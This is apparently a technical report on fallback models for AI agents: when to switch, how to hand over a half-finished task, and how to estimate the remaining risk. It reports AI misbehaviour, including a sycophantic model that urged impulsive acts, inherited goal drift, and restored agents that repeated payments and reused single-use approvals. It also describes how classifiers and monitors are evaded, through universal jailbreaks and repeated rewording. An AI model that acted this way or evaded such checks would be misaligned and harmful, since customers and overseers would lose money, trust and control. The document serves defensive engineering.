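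The 5% counts every session with at least one switch, whether the request was dangerous or harmless, so it is not a false alarm rate. The 85% drop applies only to biology, so if biology had caused half of all fallbacks, the total would have fallen by about 43%. The drop is not a false alarm rate either, because a classifier can also produce fewer fallbacks by missing more dangerous requests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no miss rate.

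A rate per session is especially uninformative about agents, because a session can be one question or a day's work. Like false alarms, switches add up over a long run. If each call to the model has a probability $q$ of triggering a switch, independently of the others, the probability of at least one switch in $n$ calls is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

With $q$ at 0.05%, a chat of 20 calls has a 1% chance of a switch, an agent run of 200 calls has a 9.5% chance, and a run of 2,000 calls has a 63% chance. If most of a service's sessions were short chats, it could report a very low switch rate even though most of its longest agent runs switched to the weaker model.

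When a conversation stays on the weaker fallback model after the first switch, that model answers many more calls than the classifier flags. In the 200-call run, the classifier fires on 0.05% of calls, but the fallback answers an average of 4.9% of them, nearly a hundred times the classifier's rate.

Successive calls in a real run aren't independent, because they share most of their text. A single suspicious file can trigger the classifier repeatedly, while a run on a harmless subject may never trigger it. An operator should measure how often the classifier fires on complete runs of its own work.

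### Benchmark scores from two models

Independent evaluators found that blocks were much more common on some kinds of work. The article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests. The classifiers blocked about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for agents.

Evaluators then had to decide whether to count Opus 4.8's answers toward Fable 5's score. Vals AI, a testing company, published one set of results that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

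The 37.6-point gap consists of questions that the classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. The two scores show how well the service performs for customers with and without fallback, but neither measures how much science Fable 5 knows.

On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The classifiers determined which tasks switched, and those tasks may have been harder to begin with, so the difference doesn't measure the harm done by switching. The combined score was 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5's 24.0%. A combined score of 22.0% would imply that about 15% of tasks switched, not 35%, so the published figures probably count tasks in different ways.

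A fair test of how much classifiers lower performance has to run the same model on the same tasks with and without them. Anthropic published such a comparison in September 2026 for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

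Evaluators also need to know which model answered. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers who read only the answers could credit Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. *Fallbacks*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its testing software, warns that testers can also mistake a refusal for a genuine failure, because refusals typically score zero. The software therefore records which model produced each response and can stop a test when a refusal occurs. A refund desk needs the same record, or it will have one error rate for two systems and be unable to tell which one needs repair.

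### Hidden degradation and its reversal

At launch, Anthropic handled requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, differently. Fable 5 answered these requests itself, but its answers were weaker by design, and it didn't tell the user. The original system card, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes at length, listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (which shift a model's internal activity in a chosen direction), and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards.

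Anthropic expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but objections began within hours. Goldman (2026) collected several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, worried about the policy's effect on medical research that involves building AI.

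Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, made a narrower argument in the Interconnects article. He found the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity frustrating but legitimate, and asked why AI research didn't have a visible filter too. He could not trust a model for his own work if it might get worse without notice.

Anthropic reversed this policy within 48 hours. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) dates the change to 11 June, after which these requests fell back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like the others. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company apologised and explained its original choice. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time, while a hidden safeguard can be narrower and raise very few false alarms. Anthropic also told Goldman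 that users might see more false alarms while it refined the visible version.

The change didn't satisfy Willison, who wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought the restriction was legitimate and that only the secrecy was a serious mistake.

Anthropic was right that visible switching helps attackers, who can keep rewriting a request until the notice no longer appears. Charging for blocked requests makes repeated attempts more expensive, and Anthropic now does this in three categories, including biology, to disrupt attacks at scale.

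But hiding the intervention makes the whole service harder to trust, because users don't know which answers are affected, even if only 0.03% are. They can't tell whether a poor answer was a mistake or a deliberate restriction, so false alarms go unreported and uncorrected.

### OpenAI's rerouting for suspected cyber misuse

OpenAI was switching models for similar reasons four months before Fable 5. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February. A fast classifier picks out material about cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then assesses how dangerous it is. OpenAI sends some of the high-risk traffic to a less capable model, which Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* identifies as GPT-5.2, citing OpenAI's documentation.

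OpenAI tuned the monitor to miss as little as possible, accepting many false alarms. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second stage caught 78% of risky prompts and 89% of risky responses. Only 37% of its flags on prompts and 24% of its flags on responses were correct. These rates don't describe ordinary traffic, but Vaughan lists complaints from programmers whose routine work triggered the monitor, including one who was only tidying up a user interface.

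OpenAI's testers were also able to evade the monitor. In 1,375 hours, they found six universal jailbreaks, methods that got past the second stage on all six test prompts. Anthropic reported that outside testers found none for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one. The two tests differed too much to be used to rank the monitors.

A false alarm could affect a Codex user more than a Fable user. Anthropic moves one conversation to another model, but according to Vaughan, repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute every request from an account until the user verified their identity or the restriction lapsed. Vaughan describes a notice in the product about the rerouting, but in *Ask HN* (2026) a subscriber complained on 12 February of being switched without notice. The subscriber had noticed slower responses and found GPT-5.2's name in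 the logs.

OpenAI's later descriptions give switching a smaller role. For GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI introduced an extra safety check during which users could choose to retry on a weaker model called Luna, and promised that the check would not switch models silently. By late July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* mentioned only the check and a possible block. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* in November, suspicious activity in the API leads to an error or a temporary loss of access. OpenAI's safeguards for Codex are separate, so these descriptions don't show that it has abandoned rerouting everywhere.

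Both companies also relax the restrictions for professionals whose identity and work they have checked. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes OpenAI's scheme, which began with GPT-5.3-Codex. Such schemes reduce false alarms among the people most likely to trigger them, without loosening the monitoring of everyone else.

### ChatGPT's switch to a safer model

OpenAI has also switched models because of how the main one might behave. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking. OpenAI had found in tests that its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

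The switch applies to one message at a time. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement posted by Willison that the switch is temporary and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. The Decoder pointed out that users would not notice the switch unless they asked. TMCnet's *GPT-5 Instant Expands Support for Sensitive Conversations* reported that OpenAI later began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, instead.

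OpenAI's published tests can be used to put a rough limit on the shared-failure rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians compared an updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations. The updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses in conversations about mental health and 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide.

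If GPT-4o failed in 100 of the mental health conversations, GPT-5 failed in 61. At worst, GPT-4o also failed in all 61, so GPT-5 as a fallback would have failed in at most 61% of the conversations where GPT-4o failed. For the self-harm conversations, the limit is 48% of GPT-4o's failures. The true rates could be far lower, because the totals don't show how many failures the two models shared. The conversations were also unusually hard, and the evaluation didn't test the live router.

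### A fallback chosen for being weaker

Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems show that a very large service can practically switch models. Software can detect a block, pass a live conversation to another model and label the answer, all within a single request. An operator could copy much of this setup, including the notices, the logs and the spare capacity for the fallback model.

The choice of fallback is harder to copy in other systems. A weaker model gives less help to someone building malware, even if it is just as willing to assist, so the switch can work even when both models share the same faults. But an AI system that handles refunds needs a fallback that can correctly handle the cases the main model got wrong, and being weaker doesn't help with that.

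The classifiers detect subjects such as virology and exploit code, so they would not fire if a refund desk's agent sent a customer's money to the wrong card. If the desk added its own trigger, it would have little reason to expect Opus 4.8 to behave better, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5's overall level of misaligned behaviour, which includes deceiving users and cooperating with misuse, was low and similar to Opus 4.8's. As with the blackmail rates, similar levels don't show whether the two models misbehave in the same situations.

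A weaker fallback model can also be easier to attack. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. That may be acceptable when the danger is the information a model could reveal, because a weaker model has less of it. On a refund desk, the danger is the payment tool, which pays out the same $300 whichever model calls it. A refund desk that switches to a weaker model should therefore lower its refund limit at the same time.

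## Choosing the replacement and handing over an unfinished task

A refund desk whose agent misbehaves needs a fallback that gets the failed orders right, can start soon enough and will still be available next year. The table compares six candidates. Its delays and costs are rough estimates for such a desk. The shared faults listed are inferred from the overlap researchers have found between models, even those from different developers.

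| Fallback | Faults it probably shares | Capability | Delay | Cost and upkeep | Misbehaviour it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model | Errors on hard orders; weakness to some attacks | Close to the main system's | Seconds | A second contract, separate instructions, new tests after either developer's updates | Flaws and unwanted goals that come from one developer's training |
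| Earlier version of the main system | Everything older than the last update | Usually a little lower | Seconds for one conversation, up to a day for a large service | Little, until the developer retires it | Faults that the last update introduced |
| Smaller model from the same family | Most training flaws, sometimes hidden traits | Lower | Seconds | Low | Occasional errors; misuse of the main system's skills |
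| Rule-based program | Mistakes in the policy or the records | Only the cases its programmers foresaw | Under a second | Almost nothing to run, but policy changes mean new code | Hostile text, unwanted goals, forbidden payments |
| Person | Misunderstood policy; trust in the agent's notes | Highest on unusual cases | Minutes to hours | Highest per order; staff need training and cover | New or disputed cases |
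| Safe stop | None, because it attempts nothing | None | Immediate | Cheap for the shop, expensive for customers who wait | Severe or unexplained misbehaviour |

A desk can combine several of these. A rule-based program could control the payment tool, another developer's model could write to the customer without being able to pay, and a person could take whatever the program can't handle. A hostile ticket might then make the fallback model write something foolish, but the model couldn't send money.

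People are affordable as a fallback, but using them for routine checks takes much more staff time. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, replayed 1,209 harmless runs of an AI agent under a rule that requires approval mainly when the agent could not fully reverse an action. The rule would have produced 1,904 approval requests, about 1.6 per run. At that rate, a desk with 1,000 conversations a day would need about 26 hours of staff time daily, assuming each request takes a minute. If a monitor flagged 1% of conversations and staff took over only those, they would handle ten a day.

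### Going back to an earlier version

When an update goes wrong, the earlier version is the easiest fallback to find, because it was doing the job the day before. In April 2025 OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o throughout ChatGPT after an update made the model sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Besides flattering users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

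OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline of the release and withdrawal of a faulty update. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Some users had the faulty version for up to five days.

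Most of the delay was the time it took to detect the problem. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users both gave good results. OpenAI released the update based on those results and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI said early on that several changes had together weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. One of them rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model's goals clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted.

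Rolling back the update removed what it had added, but GPT-4o still flattered people. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o that August and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI tested the latest GPT-4o, which may not be the version it restored in April. But OpenAI had also adjusted the restored version's system prompt, which suggests that it didn't consider the old model good enough unchanged.

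An earlier version is therefore a good fallback when the fault has a known starting date, but a poor one when the fault has been growing for several releases. An operator can check whether the old version has the same fault by running it on the inputs that exposed the problem. The operator should also check for data the faulty version left behind. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, and restoring an old model doesn't by itself remove memories that the faulty one saved.

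Developers also retire earlier versions. OpenAI has set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*), although some users consider its replacement worse. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models about to be retired. A desk that relies on a developer's old version needs to know its retirement date and have the next fallback ready before then. An open-weight model avoids the problem because the operator can keep a copy.

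### Recovery blocks and actions that nobody can undo

Changing the model is only part of the job if the old one was halfway through a task. For ordinary programs, the recovery block solves this problem by restoring the earlier state before the alternate runs. Randell (1978) presented it in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, a reprint of his 1975 paper. The lecture notes *Backward error recovery* give the notation:

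`ensure T by P else by Q else error`

Here $T$ is the acceptance test, $P$ the main program and $Q$ the alternative. A store called the recovery cache keeps the old value of each outside variable that $P$ changes, so the computer can restore those values without copying its whole memory before it runs $P$.

An agent that acts on the outside world breaks this scheme at nearly every step.

| Step | Ordinary program | Refund agent |
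|---|---|---|
| Save the state | The cache keeps every changed value | Software can save the conversation and files, but not a customer's inbox or bank balance |
| Run | Changes stay inside the computer | Payments and emails take effect elsewhere |
| Test the result | The test comes before anyone uses the result | The test may come after the money has gone |
| Restore the state | The old values return | The agent's memory returns, but the money doesn't |
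| Try the alternative | It starts where the first program started | It starts in a situation that the first agent has changed |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) describes the difference by splitting an agent's state into two parts. The first is the agent's context, the text it has read and written, which software can always cut back to an earlier point. The second is the state of the world, which software can restore only if the agent's actions are reversible.

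Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, and the agent must have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. The third condition is that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it, which rules out an email once it has arrived.

They also classified 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 in the least reversible of five classes. These are draft ratings and may be too lenient. When one author reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, he rated 67 as harder to reverse than the draft had and only six as easier.

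Restoring even a perfect backup can do damage. In tests, returning a file to its state before the agent's edit also erased changes that someone else had made since. If the refund desk restored a customer's whole record from yesterday's copy, it could erase the new address she entered this morning. The desk should restore only the fields that the agent changed.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state without undoing its actions can also make it repeat one. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent send money through a simulated bank, then crashed the agent and restored it to a point before the transfer. It sent the money again in all ten trials, but never did so in ten runs without a restore. The bank rejects a second request that carries the same reference number, but the restored agent had no memory of the first transfer and made up a new number. None of the 12 agent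 frameworks they surveyed guarantees that an action happens exactly once.

A fallback model from another developer would have the same problem, since it has no record of the first request either. The remedy is to have a program, instead of the model, build the reference number from the order and the item. The payment processor can then recognise a duplicate request whichever model sends it.

Zheng and colleagues found that restoring an agent can also let it reuse a single-use approval. They restored an agent to the moment after a manager had approved the deletion of one customer's data, and it used the approval again for a different customer. The reuse succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, and never when the server kept a list of used approvals. They propose a log of irreversible actions that software checks after every restore, but they have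 not built and tested it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a separate security analysis that used the restore features of existing frameworks to produce double payments and unauthorised email forwarding.

### A handover in six steps

Suppose that the customer with the $989.70 tablet also returned a $40 case, which she had paid for by credit card. By the time the monitor blocks the tablet refund to her Mastercard, the agent has correctly refunded the case. It has also marked the tablet as refunded in the order database and sent her an email promising $989.70 on the Mastercard. The desk could hand over as follows:

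1. Freeze the agent's permissions. The desk withdraws its access to payments, email and the database, cancels whatever is still in the queue, and revokes any approval the agent has not used.
2. Record what the agent has done. A program compiles the list from the payment processor, the mail server and the database, because the agent's own account may be wrong. If a payment's status is unclear, nobody retries it until the processor confirms what happened.
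3. Undo or compensate. The desk changes the database entry back to "awaiting refund". It can't unsend the email, so it has to send a correction. The $40 refund was right and stays.
4. Decide what history to pass on. The payment program gets the order number, the amount and the original payment method. The fallback model gets the customer's request, the list of completed actions and a note that the Mastercard promise was a mistake.
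5. Restart from a checked point. The desk confirms that the $40 has gone, that the $989.70 has not, and that the database agrees. The fallback then offers the gift card refund, and the policy gate checks that refund too.
6. Set the conditions for switching back. The main system gets no more gift-card returns until someone has found and repaired the fault.

The third step usually starts with the latest action and works backwards, because later actions may depend on earlier ones. *POLAR* describes two systems that do this. SagaLLM has a language model write a compensating action for each step when it plans a task, and STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse. If the refund desk's main system wrote the compensating actions, they could contain the same flaw as the refund, so the shop's programmers should write the common ones in advance.

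All of this requires the record from the second step. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as a return to a checkpoint plus a compensating action for every outside effect since then. The rollback takes a list of those effects as an input. Most operators will have to build this themselves, since *Always-On Agents* found any form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

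### Why the full transcript can contaminate the fallback

Passing the whole conversation to the fallback is the simplest choice and often the default. But if a hostile message caused the misbehaviour, the fallback will read that message too. The transcript may also be more persuasive than the original ticket. If a customer wrote that staff had approved a full refund and the main system replied as though this were true, the fallback sees the claim twice, the second time from the shop's own agent.

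Models can treat earlier answers as settled. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested every pairing of nine models on two benchmarks. One model wrote every reply in a conversation except the last, and the other wrote the last. When the questions were about a passage of text, the second model sometimes stuck to the first one's answers even though it could still read the passage. On a test of following instructions, switching changed the success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points, compared with the second model writing the whole conversation. Across both benchmarks, 34 of 144 switches had a statistically significant effect, compared with about seven expected by chance.

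A fallback can inherit a wrong goal in the same way. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise a simulated fund's profits while other messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini shifted to cutting emissions. Newer models largely kept to the profit goal when they ran the fund from the start, but when they took over GPT-4o-mini's transcript after 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to favour cutting emissions. Only GPT-5.1 consistently kept to its assigned goal across the trading tests. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and each test had only ten runs.

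In a related test, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money correctly, but didn't sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited. A fallback on the refund desk might handle every new order properly and still leave the agent's earlier mistakes uncorrected. Explicit instructions can help, since GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently only after the prompt stated that its task covered existing holdings as well as new money. The handover note should therefore list the mistakes that the fallback has to correct.

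Cutting the history also removes useful work. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on 500 programming tasks by switching between a weaker and a stronger model partway through. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| What the second model received | Weak to strong, Claude | Weak to strong, GPT | Strong to weak, Claude | Strong to weak, GPT |
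|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript and edited files | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| First model's summary and edited files | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Edited files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| Nothing (it did the whole task itself) | 79.2 | 83.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |

A strong model did best when it started from scratch, while a weak model benefited from a strong model's notes. For the Claude pair, restarting with the strong model was also cheaper than continuing, even counting the abandoned work ($0.90 per task compared with $1.61). For the GPT pair, restarting cost more ($0.51 compared with $0.36).

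The weak model's edits, as well as its transcript, can impair the model that takes over. When the strong Claude model took over, removing the transcript recovered 3.2 points and removing the weak model's edits recovered another 6.8. For the GPT pair, the transcript did more harm than the edits. Removing it recovered 12.2 points, and removing the edits recovered another 4.0. A handover that cleans the conversation but leaves the agent's files and database entries unchecked may miss the larger problem.

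*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in shopping, travel and search tasks, and traced part of it to habits passed on through the history. A larger Qwen model normally checked its work and the budget often, but checked much less often after reading a smaller model's history. Replacing that history with summaries raised the larger model's score from 23.7% to 29.9%. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, summaries lowered its score from 28.6% to 14.7%.

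The fallback also inherits the previous model's writing style. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that most of an inherited style faded within two turns, though some was still measurable at the twelfth. The fallback's first few replies probably deserve the closest checking.

None of these experiments switched models because a monitor had caught misbehaviour, so they may understate the harm when that is the reason for the switch. They support passing on a strong model's full history when the switch is made to save money or because of an outage. After misbehaviour, the history is suspect however capable the model was. A summary is safer only if the main system didn't write it, because the main system would repeat its own false premise. The refund desk should build the handover from its records and pass on the customer's messages as quoted text that the fallback must not treat as instructions.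 Quoted text can still mislead a language model, which is another reason to leave the payment to a program.

### Choosing the point to restart from

Restarting a task from the beginning discards sound work along with the faulty work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead lets an agent return to any earlier checkpoint it chooses, with a note on what went wrong. This raised GPT-5.4's success rate on 82 long engineering tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%.

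| What happened after a failure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The agent carried on from where it was | 62.2% |
| Files and conversation went back, and the agent kept a note | 87.8% |
| Only the files went back | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation went back, but without a note | 51.2% |
| Only the conversation went back | 43.9% |

The last two results are worse than not rolling back at all. An agent without a note can repeat the mistake, and an agent whose conversation is rolled back but whose files are not will have a false picture of its surroundings. A refund desk would create the second problem if it gave the fallback model a clean transcript without mentioning the $40 already paid out.

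On a second benchmark, restarting from the beginning with notes solved 70.8% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for carrying on and 83.1% for going back to a chosen checkpoint. Fresh starts succeeded in Ganz and colleagues' study, but there a stronger model was replacing a weaker one, whereas here the same model was trying again. Zhuang and colleagues' agents also learned from an outside test which requirement they had failed, which made it easier to choose a checkpoint. The desk, not the misbehaving agent, should choose the checkpoint, using the last point at which the desk's records confirm every completed action. Zhuang and colleagues' system restores only files in the agent's workspace, so payments and messages still need the record and the compensating actions.

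### When the main system can return

The fallback should normally finish any task it has started, because every switch can lose or distort information. The main system can then resume with new orders. Anthropic's apps follow a similar rule by leaving a conversation on the fallback until the user changes it back.

How soon the original system can return depends on why it failed. After an occasional error, it can take the next order. After a hostile message, it can go on serving other customers, as long as the monitor can recognise the same message if it comes back. A systematic flaw needs a repair, and the repaired system should handle the failed orders and variations on them correctly before it returns. An unwanted goal is harder to rule out, since an agent might behave well during a trial and return to the goal afterwards. A week of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence, and the operator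 may have to replace the model permanently.

The main system's conversation history can also undermine its repair. Menon and colleagues had models pursue one goal for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to the opposite goal and kept the conversation in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. So if the desk repairs its agent by rewriting the instructions, it should also start a new conversation.

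The best approach is different when models alternate for other reasons. Choi and colleagues switched repeatedly between a strong and a weak model. In all 16 combinations of task, model pair and starting order, they got better results by keeping the strong model's full history and summarising the weak model's than by passing on both in full. If the refund desk's main system was offline for an hour because of an outage, it can have its own history back with a summary of what the fallback did, but its own history should be left out if it was taken offline for misbehaving.

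Before the main system handles money again, it can propose refunds without access to the payment tool while the fallback issues the actual refunds, and staff can review the cases where the two differ. The main system can then start with small live orders, where a refund limit of $50 would cap the loss on each order if the repair did not work.

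## Testing a pair of systems and calculating the remaining risk

An operator who has chosen a monitor, a fallback and a handover procedure still needs to know how often the whole arrangement will do something forbidden. Testing each part separately won't show this. *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) shows that separate reliability figures for a program and its checker can't predict how reliable the two are together, because the checker matters only on inputs where the program fails. The same is true of a fallback, so the most important tests use cases that the main system gets wrong.

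### The test procedure

For the refund desk, the procedure has six steps:

1. Collect orders on which the main system broke policy. They can come from audits of past orders, customer complaints, the monitor's alarms and staged attacks. Label each one with its source and the kind of failure.
2. Recreate the state that the fallback would inherit, including the handover note, any payment already sent and any half-changed record.
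3. Run the fallback, and have a person score the result from the payment records and the refund policy.
4. Divide the number of orders the fallback also got wrong by the number tested. This is the shared-failure rate.
5. Run the fallback on the monitor's false alarms as well, and count how often it breaks policy on these.
6. Repeat the tests after every update to the main system, the monitor, the fallback, or the prompts and tools they use.

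The second step is easy to skip. A fallback that handles an order correctly from a clean start may get it wrong after reading the main system's promise of a Mastercard refund, so tests that only use clean starts can underestimate the shared-failure rate.

The last step is necessary even if only one component has changed. Popov and Strigini point out that a checker sees the main system's outputs as well as the customers' inputs. A new main system therefore gives the monitor different outputs to judge, even if customers make the same requests, so the monitor's miss rate can change although the monitor itself has not. The fallback's failure rate can also change, because the new main system fails on different orders.

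It also helps to record each system's result on every test, not just whether both failed. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives an example in which two systems fail on 0.1% and 0.05% of inputs. The example starts from the pessimistic assumption that about half of the better system's failures are shared. After 10,000 tests without a joint failure, someone who knows only that should still assign a 5% chance to a joint failure rate above 0.029%. If the records show that the systems failed ten times and five times but never together, the 0.029% drops to 0.018%. If all five of the better system's failures were shared, someone who counted only joint failures would be too optimistic.

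The calculation is flawed because the estimated rate of joint failure goes up if neither system fails in any test. This happens because the example treats the two individual failure rates as known for certain, so the only way to account for so few failures is to assume that the failures overlap.

### How many cases are enough

If the fallback's true failure rate on a set of cases is $r$, the chance that it handles $n$ independent cases without failing is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $r$ gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, roughly $3/n$. No failures in 300 cases therefore means a rate of at most about 1%. The last column of the table shows how many ordinary orders it takes, on average, to produce that many main-system failures if the main system breaks policy on one order in 1,000.

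| Main-system failures tested | Upper limit if the fallback never fails | Upper limit if it fails once | Ordinary orders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 3 million |

Few fallbacks will pass every test. If one fails on 9 of 30 cases, its estimated failure rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 49%. With 90 failures in 300 cases, the range narrows to about 25–35%.

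These limits assume that the cases are independent. Three hundred tickets generated from one attack message provide little more evidence than one case. Running each case ten times shows how much the fallback's results vary but adds no new cases. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops cautious estimates for tests that may not be independent. A simpler precaution is to group similar failures and count the groups.

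The last column is discouraging. Suppose an operator wants to show that the two systems fail together on fewer than one order in 100,000. It could watch the pair handle 300,000 orders without a joint failure, or it could collect 300 failures of the main system and show that the fallback handles them all. Collecting those failures also takes about 300,000 orders, so the second method saves effort only if the operator already has an archive of failures or can provoke them. Provoked failures may not resemble the ones that happen naturally.

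### The remaining risk

Five quantities determine how often the arrangement as a whole breaks policy:

- $p$ is the share of orders on which the main system would commit a violation.
- $m$ is the monitor's miss rate, the share of those violations it fails to catch.
- $s$ is the shared-failure rate, here measured on the violations that the monitor does catch.
- $f$ is the false alarm rate, the share of properly handled orders on which the monitor fires anyway.
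- $b$ is the share of false alarms on which the fallback commits a violation of its own.

A violation can reach the customer in three ways. The main system commits one and the monitor misses it, with probability $pm$. Or the monitor catches it and the fallback fails too, with probability $p(1-m)s$. Or the main system was behaving, the monitor fired anyway and the fallback did something wrong, with probability $(1-p)fb$. Adding these gives

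$$\text{remaining risk} = p\,[m + (1-m)s] + (1-p)fb.$$

Take a main system that breaks policy on one order in 1,000 ($p = 0.001$), a monitor that misses a tenth of violations ($m = 0.1$) and raises false alarms on 2% of good orders ($f = 0.02$), and a fallback with $s = 0.3$ and $b = 0.005$. Out of a million orders:

| What happens | Orders | Violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Main system breaks policy, monitor misses it | 100 | Yes |
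| Monitor catches it, fallback fails too | 270 | Yes |
| Monitor catches it, fallback gets it right | 630 | No |
| False alarm, fallback breaks policy | 100 | Yes |
| False alarm, fallback gets it right | 19,880 | No |
| No violation and no alarm | 979,020 | No |

The arrangement reduces violations from 10 to about 4.7 per 10,000 orders. About 1 of those 4.7 comes from false alarms and would not have happened without the fallback. The monitor switches systems 20,880 times, and only 900 of those switches, or about 4%, are justified.

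The next table shows what each improvement would achieve by itself.

| Change | Violations per 10,000 orders |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7 |
| Halve the miss rate | 4.3 |
| Halve the false alarm rate, or the fallback's violation rate on false alarms | 4.2 |
| A monitor that misses nothing | 4.0 |
| Halve the shared-failure rate | 3.3 |
| A fallback that shares no failures | 2.0 |

In this example, halving the shared-failure rate reduces the remaining risk more than a perfect monitor would. In general, an operator who can halve either $m$ or $s$ should halve the larger one. The uncertainty in $s$ matters for the same reason. If the 30% estimate came from only 30 cases, the remaining risk could plausibly be anywhere from 3.3 to 6.4 in 10,000.

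A lower miss rate also tends to come with more false alarms. With the error rates of Claude Code's two-stage classifier and the other figures unchanged, 4.4 violations per 10,000 orders would remain. With the error rates of the more sensitive first stage alone, 7.7 would remain, because the fallback would handle many more orders that didn't need it.

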